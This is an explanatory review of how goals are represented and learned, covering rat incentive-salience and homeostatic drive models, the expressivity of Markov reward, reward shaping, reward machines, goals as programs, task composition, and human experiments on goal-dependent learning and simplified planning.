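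A stored model-free value cannot explain the rats' sudden attraction to the lever, because every experience that shaped that value was bad. A planner that valued saltiness by remembering how salt had tasted would not be attracted to the lever either. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats had learned that the lever predicted a strongly salty taste, separately from how unpleasant the taste was. The rats' bodily state then gave the taste a new value. Dayan and Berridge call this process model-based because it depends on knowing which outcome is coming, but it may not involve much thought. They cite an older experiment in which rats still revalued what they had learned about salt after their neocortex was removed.

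### The incentive-salience model

The idea that bodily state affects how strongly a cue attracts an animal predates this experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra suggested that cues take on some of the motivating properties of the rewards they predict. In the 1980s, Toates added that a cue's effect depends on the animal's internal state, so the smell of cooking attracts a hungry person more than a full one.

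Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this into an equation. "Incentive salience" is their name for the pull of a cue or a reward, and they calculate it as

$$\tilde V(s_t)=\tilde r(r_t,\kappa)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) is the learned value of what comes next, and γ is the discount factor. The positive number κ represents the animal's bodily state. When that state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt makes salt cues more attractive without affecting sugar cues.

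Zhang and colleagues allow κ to rescale the reward *r* in two ways, as κ*r* or as *r* + log κ. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and the salt appetite raises κ to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, which would make the lever more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives 0.3, and the rat approaches. Multiplying by a negative κ would also turn repulsion into attraction, but it would reverse the rat's ranking of a set of salt solutions, so the one it had disliked most would become its favourite.

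The model's weakness is that its form depends on the result being explained. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a reward only gains or loses value, and addition when its value changes sign. So the model can describe the salt result but would not have predicted it. Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped devise the model, accept that κ describes how much the value changes but not how the brain changes it.

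Because κ alters only the immediate reward, the model predicts that a state that raises κ should increase the value of the cue just before the reward more than that of an earlier cue. Suppose two cues come in sequence, followed by sugar worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the early cue is worth 9 and the late cue 10. If a drug raises κ to 2, the late cue rises to 20 and the early one stays at 9. Zhang and colleagues tested this with amphetamine, which stimulates the brain's dopamine system, in rats that had learned such a sequence. They recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. Amphetamine mainly increased firing in response to the late cue, even though the rats could already predict the sugar from the early cue.

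### Liking, wanting and reasoned desire

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat liking, wanting and learning as separate parts of reward. Liking is the pleasure of getting something. Experimenters judge it in rats by their reactions to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at a pleasant taste and gape at a disgusting one. Wanting here means incentive salience, rather than the everyday sense of wanting what one expects to like. A cue can trigger it without any thought about the result. It differs from the reasoned desire for an outcome in Dickinson's definition of goal-directed action.

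Wanting and reasoned desire can conflict. Someone with an addiction may feel a strong urge at the sight of a drug while expecting little pleasure from it and wishing to abstain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive, which amounts to a permanently high κ for drug cues. This explains why accurate beliefs about the drug so often fail to remove the urge, though it extends the theory a long way beyond rats and sugar.

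Both wanting and liking changed in the salt experiment, so it does not separate the two. More than 80% of the rats showed signs of liking in response to the salt lever before they had tasted the salt again. The amphetamine experiment separates them better, because the drug increased neural firing in response to the cue but not to the sugar itself.

Wanting and reasoned desire also differ in how they depend on dopamine. Dayan and Berridge report that blocking dopamine receptors with drugs weakens a cue's pull, yet rats on these drugs can still learn what a food is worth in a new bodily state by tasting it. Dopamine's role in salt appetite is less clear. Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and salt appetite together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors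 there did not affect salt appetite, although it did affect how much water the animals drank.

Burton and Balleine connect liking to reasoned desire. They propose that hunger changes an animal's emotional response to eating a food, and that the animal uses this response to set the food's value as a goal. This would explain why a rat has to eat the pellet while hungry before it changes how much it presses the lever. Hunger has already changed how much the rat would enjoy the pellet, but the rat doesn't take this into account when planning until it has that experience.

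### Reward as a reduction in drive

Neither incentive learning nor κ explains why food should be worth more to a hungry animal in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive this from the body's need for stability. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point, the level at which it ought to be. Drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points:

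$$D(H)=\left(\sum_{i}\left|h_i^{*}-h_i\right|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the present level of quantity *i* and *h*ᵢ* is its set point. If an outcome changes the body's state from *H* to *H* + *K*, its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

Keramati and Gutkin require *n* to be greater than *m*, and *m* to be greater than 1. For a single need, the drive is then the deficit raised to the power *n*/*m*. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 3, this is the deficit to the power 4/3. A meal that supplies 4 units then has the following rewards:

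| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.3 | −6.3 |

A hungrier animal gets more reward from the same meal because drive rises faster than the deficit. If an animal has no deficit, the meal pushes it past its set point and is therefore a punishment. The theory therefore differs from models that multiply meal size by hunger level, in which a bigger meal is always better for an animal that is at all hungry.

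The formula also implies that one need reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal with a food deficit of 10 also has a water deficit of 10, the meal's reward falls from 10.6 to 4.7. The formula implies risk aversion too. At a food deficit of 10 with no thirst, an even chance of 8 units or nothing has an average reward of about 9.5, less than the 10.6 from a certain meal of 4. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence for such effects in animals, including hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. But they chose the range of *n* and *m* to produce these effects, so the match is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

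Their main result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. If time passes in steps, and *D*ₜ is the drive at step *t*, the total discounted reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change *D*₀, the drive it starts with, so it can increase its reward only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting (γ = 1), the last term drops out. Every increase in drive can cancel against a later decrease, so only the first and last states matter. An agent that nearly starved and then ate until it was full would score as well as one that ate regularly. On this theory, preferring sooner rewards is therefore rational because it keeps the body close to its set points.

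The theory revives Hull's idea that reward is relief from a drive, which several findings had called into question. For example, food injected into a vein meets the need but is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much an outcome will reduce the drive, instead of waiting for digestion. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Water by either route satisfied thirst equally well, so animals apparently rely on different signals to stop drinking and to learn where to drink.

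Animals also prepare for needs that have not yet arisen. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but if a cue precedes every injection, the drop shrinks over several days. When experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Hull's theory has trouble explaining this, since there is no drive to reduce when the cue appears. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learns the response because it reduces the later deviation from normal temperature. They argue that the incentive-salience model can't explain the response, because κ depends on the animal's state at the time of the cue, when its temperature is still normal.

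The theory might also explain part of what κ leaves out. Strong salt is punishing to a rat with enough sodium because it pushes the body past its set point, but it brings a sodium-deficient rat closer to that point. If the rat expects a salty taste and treats it as a sign of sodium, the salt lever should become attractive as soon as the deficiency begins, as it did.

However, an agent that plans in this way would outperform the rats in Balleine's experiments. It would know from its own hunger that the pellets had become more valuable, and would press harder without having to eat one first. Rats seem to calculate something like this for cues but not for actions. A model-free agent that learned a separate value of pressing for each level of hunger would do worse than the rats, because it would have to press while hungry to learn that pressing had become more valuable, whereas the rats only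 had to eat the pellets while hungry.

### Rolls on rewards as goals

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives a broader account in which genes specify rewards and punishers, which serve as the goals of action. He estimates that about a hundred of them may need no learning, including sweet tastes, pain and pleasant touch. Animals learn which other things predict these rewards and punishers, and then which actions obtain or avoid them. Rolls defines a motivational state as one in which an animal acts to get an expected reward or avoid a punisher, and an emotion as the state that follows when the reward or punisher arrives or fails to arrive. For example, someone working for praise is motivated, and is then happy if the praise comes or perhaps angry if it doesn't.

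Rolls holds that an animal that has eaten a food until full will not work for that food on the very next occasion. This fits with incentive learning better than it first appears to, because the animal tastes the food as it becomes full.

He also describes a separate reasoning system, which can find other ways to obtain the same rewards or pursue different goals. For example, a dieter may find a dessert as rewarding as ever but turn it down for her health. A single drive formula does not easily produce such conflicts.

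Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. Keramati and Gutkin object that such definitions are circular: if reward is whatever animals seek, saying that they seek reward explains nothing. They instead define reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit, which a physiologist can measure without watching what the animal does. But their definition covers far fewer goals. Praise can count as a reward under Rolls's definition, but it is hard to say which bodily quantity it would restore.

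### Goals with no bodily need behind them

The runner from Boston is a problem for all the drive-based accounts. Training makes her tired, hungry and sore, so in the short run it moves her away from several set points. Keramati and Gutkin can explain some such goals through learning. Money, for example, reduces no drive itself, but it can gain value because it predicts food and shelter. A marathon may bring admiration or better health, but many people would run one without expecting those benefits to meet a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. Their theory can explain this only if chess also reduces some drive.

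A theorist could add a set point for curiosity or achievement. But unless someone could measure the deficit independently of the behaviour it was supposed to explain, this would bring back the circularity that the physiological definition was meant to avoid. Drive does not fully explain even eating. To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward that does not depend on drive.

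*On the origin of the reward function* also starts from outcomes that evolution has made good or bad, and suggests conditioned reinforcement and social learning as further sources of reward. Conditioned reinforcement gives money its value, and social learning could presumably explain why someone who grows up among runners comes to care about marathons. Rolls's reasoning system can supply such goals too, but that does not explain why it would choose running a marathon over playing the cello.

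Unlike many other goals, bodily needs return after they are satisfied. A rat that has eaten will be hungry again tomorrow, but a runner who finishes a marathon may never want to run another.

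## How goals are represented and combined

A runner's goal of finishing the Boston Marathon in under four hours can be represented in several ways. It could be a description of a target state, in which she has crossed the finish line and the clock shows less than four hours. It could be a reward function that gives 10 points for reaching that state and none for any other. It could also be a logical formula about her whole season, or a small program that scores a record of what she did. These forms differ in which goals they can express and in how easily an agent can plan with them.

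### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho compare the forms a goal can take using a distinction from linguistics between form (syntax) and meaning (semantics). They take the meaning of a goal to be a preference over policies, so two goals with different forms mean the same if they rank the agent's policies in the same order. For example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same, but the second is easier to plan with because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

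On this view, a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards and penalties. If the reward for finishing the marathon were 20 instead of 10, and the penalty for stretching 1 instead of 0.5, every value would double and the runner would stretch in the same circumstances.

An agent also has to combine goals, and Abel and Ho show why it can't do this by blending the behaviours it already has. Suppose a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one that lies to one side of the direct route. On another occasion it wants the big cheese and a small pink one on the other side. For each goal, the best path bends out to the small cheese and then back to the big one. The average of the two paths runs straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. A rat that wants all three has to combine the goals first and then work out a path.

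### A goal that no reward function fits

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which goals a designer can convey to a learning agent through reward. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step. One kind of goal they studied is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses such a goal if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one from the starting state. They proved that for some sets no Markov reward function does this.

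Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does, and each room has a left and a right button. The goal is to press the same button in both rooms. Rewarding the left button in each room doesn't express this goal, because always pressing left then earns the most and always pressing right earns the least, although both achieve the goal.

No other choice of rewards works either. Since the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, the discounted numbers of visits to the two rooms, *d*₁ and *d*₂, are the same under every policy. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rewards in the two rooms, the value of pressing *x* in the first room and *y* in the second is

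$$V(x,y)=d_1R_1(x)+d_2R_2(y)$$

Adding up the values of the two acceptable policies gives

$$V(L,L)+V(R,R)=d_1[R_1(L)+R_1(R)]+d_2[R_2(L)+R_2(R)]=V(L,R)+V(R,L)$$

The acceptable policies and the unacceptable ones have the same total. If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be larger, so no reward function can express the goal. (Abel and colleagues' own example requires different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with one room's buttons relabelled.)

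*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a set of policies can be the optimal ones under some reward. One must be able to describe the set by listing the permitted actions in each state and leaving the agent free to choose any of them. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also fails, because if all three are permitted, playing rock every time is just as good.

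Goals that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward function. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer of the sets a reward function could express. A reasonably fast algorithm can find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. The designer has to know the environment, though, because a goal may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward function working in both.

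A designer can also use more than one reward. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the button example, ignoring discounting, one score could add a point for pressing left in the first room and subtract a point for pressing left in the second, while another does the reverse. Pressing the same button in both rooms keeps both scores at 0, and pressing different buttons makes one of them negative. Requiring both scores to be at least 0 therefore selects the right policies.

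### Is reward enough?

The idea that a single reward can represent any goal is known as the reward hypothesis. In Richard Sutton's version, everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a preference over histories, meaning sequences of what the agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. They also assume that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, its histories are always preferable. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from one experience to another, then represents the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

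1. It compares any two gambles, even if only to rank them equal.
2. It doesn't go round in circles.
3. It doesn't change when the same alternative is mixed into both options. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to one for a banana or chocolate.
4. It has break-even points. If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
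5. Putting the same experience in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends on the experience, but can't reverse it.

The buttons goal violates the last condition because the better button in the second room is whichever one the agent pressed in the first. The other four conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they are sufficient if the reward may depend on the whole history.

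Some apparently sensible goals also break the classical axioms. Suppose the runner wants to get as fit as possible while keeping her risk of injury to 10% at most. Plan A improves her fitness by 5 points with a 10% risk, and plan B by 8 points with a 20% risk, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she follows her plan or rests, which has no risk and no benefit. Plan B then brings an average gain of 4 points at a 10% risk, and plan A a gain of 2.5 points at a 5% risk. Both are within her limit, so she now prefers B. Adding the same chance of rest to both plans has reversed her preference. She could avoid this by trading injury risk against fitness at a fixed rate, but then she would no longer have a limit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects more broadly that the hypothesis excludes goals whose outcomes people can't compare or can't measure on a common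 scale, perhaps including justice and mercy.

In 2021, David Silver and colleagues made the related claim that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence and its various abilities. The theorems don't refute this, since they concern which goals a reward can express, not which abilities an agent develops by pursuing reward. Defenders of reward also have good replies on expressiveness. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer who wants a particular deterministic policy can always reward the agent with +1 when its action matches that policy and −1 when it doesn't. In practice, the designer often needs only one acceptable policy. A reward for pressing left in both rooms produces an agent that does what the goal requires, even though the reward rules out an equally good alternative.

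Another reply is to add information to the state. If the state records which button the agent pressed last, a reward for pressing the same button again solves the problem.

Both replies have drawbacks. A designer who rewards each correct action must already know the correct actions, which leaves the agent little to work out. If the state has to record everything that might matter, the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning becomes impractical. Reward can probably express most goals if the state is rich enough, but such a state already contains much of the goal.

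### Rewards along the way

A reward function can express a goal correctly and still be hard to learn from. If a runner is rewarded only for finishing a marathon, she gets no guidance during her months of training. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. In Abel and Ho's example, the runner stays motivated by also trying to beat her time from the day before.

Suppose she gives herself a point for every minute by which she beats the previous day's time on a practice route, with no penalty for being slower. If she improves steadily from 45 minutes to 35, she earns 10 points. But if she alternates between 45 minutes and 40, she earns 5 points every other day for as long as she likes. The best policy under this reward is to keep alternating, and eventually these points outweigh anything she could get for the marathon. If she also loses a point for every minute she slips back, each cycle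 adds up to zero.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general rule in 1999. An added reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where Φ is a "potential", a number for how promising a state is, and the agent moves from *s* to *s*′. With rewards of any other form, the best behaviour may change. When the agent adds up these rewards with discounting, each Φ cancels against the next, and only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. (This assumes that Φ stays within bounds.) Potential-based shaping therefore changes the form of a goal but not its meaning. Abel and Ho apply the same idea to world models, which can leave out details that make no difference to the goal.

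Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing a drive comes close to this form, with the negative of the drive as the potential, but its later term isn't multiplied by γ. With discounting, the terms therefore don't cancel completely, and the reward makes bodily stability a goal in its own right rather than only helping the agent towards some other goal.

### Goals about order and time

A target state specifies where the agent should end up, but not what should happen on the way there. Linear temporal logic can express both. It adds operators such as *F* (eventually) and *G* (always) to ordinary logic, so that the goal of finishing the marathon without ever getting injured becomes

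$$F\,\text{finish}\;\wedge\;G\,\neg\,\text{injured}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The runner doesn't have to decide how many points an injury is worth, which is an advantage because people find such values hard to set. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". However, a formula is either true or false. If an agent just tries to maximize the probability that it comes true, a twisted ankle in the first week counts as no better than never having trained.

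To plan for a goal of this kind, an agent has to remember how far it has got. A reward machine tracks this with a few internal states, which change as the agent completes or violates parts of the goal, and gives out reward accordingly. For the buttons it needs three states: nothing pressed yet, left pressed first, and right pressed first. Once the machine's state is part of the agent's state, the reward is Markov again, and the agent can use dynamic programming, which calculates the values of earlier states from those of later ones.

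This memory can grow large. Tracking which of three cheeses a rat has eaten requires distinguishing up to 8 combinations. With ten objects to collect in any order, there are 1,024 combinations, and the agent may need a value for every place under each one.

### Goals as programs

A program can track progress like a reward machine and can also count, compare and calculate a score. Robotics researchers already write goals as programs. In *InterEvolve* (2026), a goal for a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects is a program made of stages, each with its own reward code and completion condition. A stage can continue until its condition is met, require the robot to hold a position for some time, time out, or send the robot back to an earlier stage.

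Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked whether programs can also capture goals that people make up. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom, with toys and other objects, and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could explore the room, play their game and revise it. The researchers translated the 98 usable games by hand into a small programming language. Each program defines what the player has to do and how it is scored, and some also define how to set up the room or when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

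The games often reused the same structures. Of 126 structures in the programs, the five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. The games also reflected knowledge of how objects behave. People proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but not stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It scores a program by adding up 89 weighted features, including the program's complexity, whether any part is redundant and whether its parts relate to one another. To set the weights, they trained the model to score the human games above corrupted versions, in which a random part of the program had been replaced. To invent games, the model repeatedly picks one from its collection and changes it at random. It sorts games into types and keeps a new game if it is the first of its type or scores higher than the current game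 of that type. This stops one successful type from taking over the collection.

A hundred new participants rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. Generated games of a type that people had also invented did not differ significantly from the human ones on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and human-likeness. On five-point scales, generated games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower than the human games for human-likeness, and about one point lower for ease of understanding and fun. Their parts often made sense individually but didn't form a coherent game. One, for example, combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks.

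The result for matched games is weaker than it sounds, because the raters didn't agree very well and the margin of error allows a difference of about 0.7 points in human-likeness. The researchers also left out eight games that were unclear or too complex to model, and they acknowledge that there is no obvious way to write a goal like doing well in school as a program. Still, a model that had seen only 98 examples produced new games that people found plausible. A learner that sets its own goals could presumably use something similar.

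More expressive forms of goal tend to be harder to plan with. The table compares these forms, partly following Abel and Ho's comparison.

| Form of goal | What it can express | How easily an agent can plan with it |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | Where to end up, but not how to get there or what it is worth | Easily, by searching for a route |
| Markov reward | Trade-offs between outcomes, but nothing that depends on unrecorded history | Easily, by dynamic programming |
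| Temporal formula or reward machine | Order, repetition and conditions that must always hold | By dynamic programming with added memory, which may be large |
| Program | All of these, with counting and scoring | It depends on the program |

### An algebra of tasks

The rat with three cheeses had to plan again for its combined goal. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions under which an agent can combine what it has learned without any new learning. Their agent moves around a grid of four rooms. It learns to reach either of the top rooms as one task and either of the left rooms as another. For "top or left", each room gets the higher of its two rewards, and for "top and left", the lower. For "not top", the high and low rewards swap.

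Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging the rewards, which leads to mistakes. Suppose an agent receives 2 for reaching a desired room and 0 for any other, and loses 0.1 for each step. If the goal is "top and left", only the top-left room is correct, but averaging still gives the top-right and bottom-left rooms a reward of 1. If the top-left room is more than ten steps further away than the top-right one, the agent goes to the wrong room.

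Taking the lower reward defines the combined task correctly, but ordinary values aren't enough for the agent to carry it out. An agent in the bottom-right room has learned that the nearest top room is the top-right one and the nearest left room is the bottom-left one, so neither value contains any information about the top-left room. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate value for reaching each room, with a large penalty for ending up in a different one. The agent can then combine these values in the same way as the rewards and go to the best room. After learning two tasks, it can perform 16 combinations of them, including "top or left, but not both". The method also worked in a simple video game, where an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares.

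Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that the agent needs to learn only two sets of values, one for the case where every room is desirable and one for the case where none is. For any new task, it takes the value of each desired room from the first set and of every other room from the second. This works because a task in this setting is just a set of desired end states.

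The guarantee requires that actions have deterministic results and that tasks differ only in which end states are desirable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that the method stayed close to optimal when they relaxed these assumptions in experiments. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which random outcomes mean that each set of goals may need its own policy, and 40 possible goals form about a trillion sets.

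Abel and Ho mention the marathon and avoiding injury as two goals that the algebra could combine. The basic algebra doesn't fit this pair well, because injury is partly a matter of chance and avoiding it is a condition on the whole season rather than an end state. The rat's three cheeses don't fit either, since the rat can't be at all of them at once. "Skill machines", a later extension, handle sequences by using a reward machine to select the combination of skills for each stage and by tracking violated conditions.

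### Which forms do brains use?

The best evidence is for something like reward and value, and it comes from prediction-error signals in brain scans taken during the two-step task. These signals don't show that the brain stores a goal as a reward function. In the salt experiment, the rats' knowledge of the lever was closer to a target state with an adjustable value than to a fixed table of rewards.

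The evidence that people think in something like programs is indirect. They built their games out of reusable parts, which fits that idea, but ordinary language has reusable parts too, and the researchers wrote the programs themselves. The work on reward machines and the task algebra concerns artificial agents and doesn't test whether brains do anything similar.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone in which form people store a goal, because two forms with the same meaning lead to the same best behaviour. Any difference would have to show up in what people find easy, how quickly they plan and what mistakes they make. For example, if people store a goal in the form in which they first hear it, those told to cook at home more should come up with a plan faster than those told to eat out less.

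## How a goal changes what is noticed, learned and planned with

The Markov decision process takes an agent's states and actions as given, so the agent's goal can affect only the rewards. A designer can decide in advance which situations a simulated rat can tell apart and which actions it can take, but a real rat has to work these out for itself. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that what the rat settles on depends on its goal, so a goal alters states and actions as well as rewards. In their example, two skiers are on the same slope, one racing in a slalom and the other looking for friends. The racer might notice the gates and the ice and think about when to turn, while the other might notice people's jackets and think about where to stop.

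They cite evidence for each part of the claim. For states, the evidence comes from people in a brain scanner who imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current goal, as well as which object it was. For actions, it comes from children, who fetched things from a room efficiently when that was their only task, but added unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor, when they had to do it playfully. For rewards, it comes from people choosing the best or the worst of several items. When the items were more valuable, people tended to choose the best one faster and the worst one more slowly, so the effect of value on speed depended on the goal.

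The scans show that a goal changes how the brain responds to an object, but not that the goal changes what the person learns about the object. The children's behaviour could also be explained by an ordinary reward for having fun. The evidence on rewards is stronger because experimenters have turned meaningless pictures into outcomes that people learn from.

### How a picture becomes a reward

An outcome can become rewarding without the learned associations that give money its value. In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues found that people can learn from an abstract picture they have never seen, if they know it counts as success. But they learn less well from such pictures than from points. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) reports six experiments on why.

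Participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images. Each image came up 12 times in a block. In some blocks, a correct key press earned "+1". In others, each trial began with two pictures, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct press made the goal picture appear. Participants then pressed another key to "collect" it, so the experimenters could tell whether they had recognised it and how quickly.

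Molinaro and Collins propose that people at first compare each outcome with a goal picture held in working memory, the small store for information in current use. This takes up room they need for learning the keys. If the goal pictures have something simple in common, people can replace them with a short rule, such as "purple is good", and move that rule to long-term memory. Molinaro and Collins call this reward function compression.

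| Experiment | People analysed | What varied | Correct key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | One to four pairs of pictures in a block | Fewer with more pairs |
| 2 | 51 | Whether a single feature distinguished goals from nongoals | More when it did |
| 3 | 90 | Points, or a new goal picture on every trial | 80% with points, 67% with pictures |
| 4 | 93 | Points, or the same goal picture throughout | 80% with points, 77% with the picture |
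| 5 | 51 | Whether a picture came back on 75%, 50% or 25% of trials | 66%, 61% and 64% |
| 6 | 51 | Whether a picture kept its label or switched between "goal" and "nongoal" | 62% if it kept it, 55% if it switched |

Experiment 3 closely repeats the 2022 study. People did better than the 33% expected from guessing, which shows that they learned from the new pictures. Participants responded correctly to 95% of the outcomes in these blocks, which counts against McDougle and colleagues' suggestion that people sometimes fail to take in or recognise the goal picture. In Experiment 4, where the goal picture never changed, the disadvantage of learning from pictures instead of points almost disappeared. By the last two times each image appeared, people were right 92% of the time with the picture and 93% with points. Their preference for the goal picture over the nongoal one also rose from 0.05 at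 the start to 0.65, measured on a five-point scale.

In Experiment 5, repeating a picture more often did not reliably help, which is evidence against explaining this result by practice with the picture instead of compression. In Experiment 6, people did worse when a picture's label kept switching. This suggests they were not just reading the label afresh on every trial, because then the labels from earlier trials shouldn't have mattered.

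Experiment 1 fits the idea that having many goals overloads working memory. If its coefficient can be interpreted like those in the other experiments, accuracy fell by about four percentage points for each extra pair. Participants never had to remember more than one pair at a time, so the drop must have come from keeping track of goals across trials.

Experiment 2 is the most direct test. The pictures showed figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, a single feature was enough to identify the goals; for example, every filled figure was a goal. In others, participants had to consider all three features. The number of goals and how often each appeared were the same, but people learned better when one feature was enough. The difference was about 0.46 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores, calculated from the reported test.

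This doesn't prove that people stored a rule. When all three features matter, each goal figure has more nongoal look-alikes, so someone who judged figures by their similarity to earlier ones would also get more confused. Molinaro and Collins leave open whether people use rules, similarity or both. They also found that people who were quicker to collect the goal picture learned the keys better, which fits the idea that easier recognition frees up working memory. But this is a correlation, and none of the experiments measured working memory separately.

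A short rule can also leave out part of what someone wanted. Molinaro and Collins connect this with "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for people adopting a simple measure in place of the richer values it stood for. A runner who wants to get fit and enjoy herself may start counting weekly miles because they are easy to check, then run through an injury to reach 40.

### Planning with fewer details

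People also simplify the world in which they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call such a simplified model a construal. They propose that people choose a construal by weighing the value of the plan it leads to against the number of details it contains:

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation". *c* is the set of details that the person keeps, and |*c*| is the number of those details. π*c* is the best plan according to the simplified model, and *U* is what that plan is worth in the real environment.

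Suppose a maze has three obstacles, only one of which is on the route a person would otherwise take. A good plan earns her 10 points, and she loses 1 point for each obstacle she keeps in mind. If she keeps all three in mind, she makes a good plan and scores 7. If she keeps only the relevant one in mind, she makes the same plan and scores 9. If she keeps none in mind, she plans to walk straight through the obstacle, which looks excellent in her simplified model but earns only 4 points in the real maze. She should therefore keep only the relevant obstacle in mind, unless remembering it would lose her more than 6 points, in which case she would score higher by ignoring it.

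Reinforcement learning has a stricter standard, value equivalence, which requires a simplified model to give every policy the agent is considering the same value as the real environment does. If she is only considering routes that stay clear of the two irrelevant obstacles, a model without them meets this standard. Ho and colleagues' account, value-guided construal, also lets her drop a detail that matters a little. If forgetting an obstacle would lower the value of her plan from 10 to 9.5, and the effort of remembering it counts as 1 on the same scale, she does better to forget it.

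To test the account, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for every standard-deviation increase in the model's probability that a person would keep the obstacle. The result was similar when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving, so they had to plan the whole route in advance.

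To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. After each maze, 78 participants saw two obstacles and said which one had been in it. The model predicted both how accurate and how confident they were, even after the researchers accounted for two control groups. One group had looked at the same patterns without planning a route, and the other had followed "breadcrumbs" along a route someone else had planned.

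In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the model predicted they would keep, and looked at them for longer. The mouse movements track planning as it happens, although having to uncover each obstacle may change how people plan.

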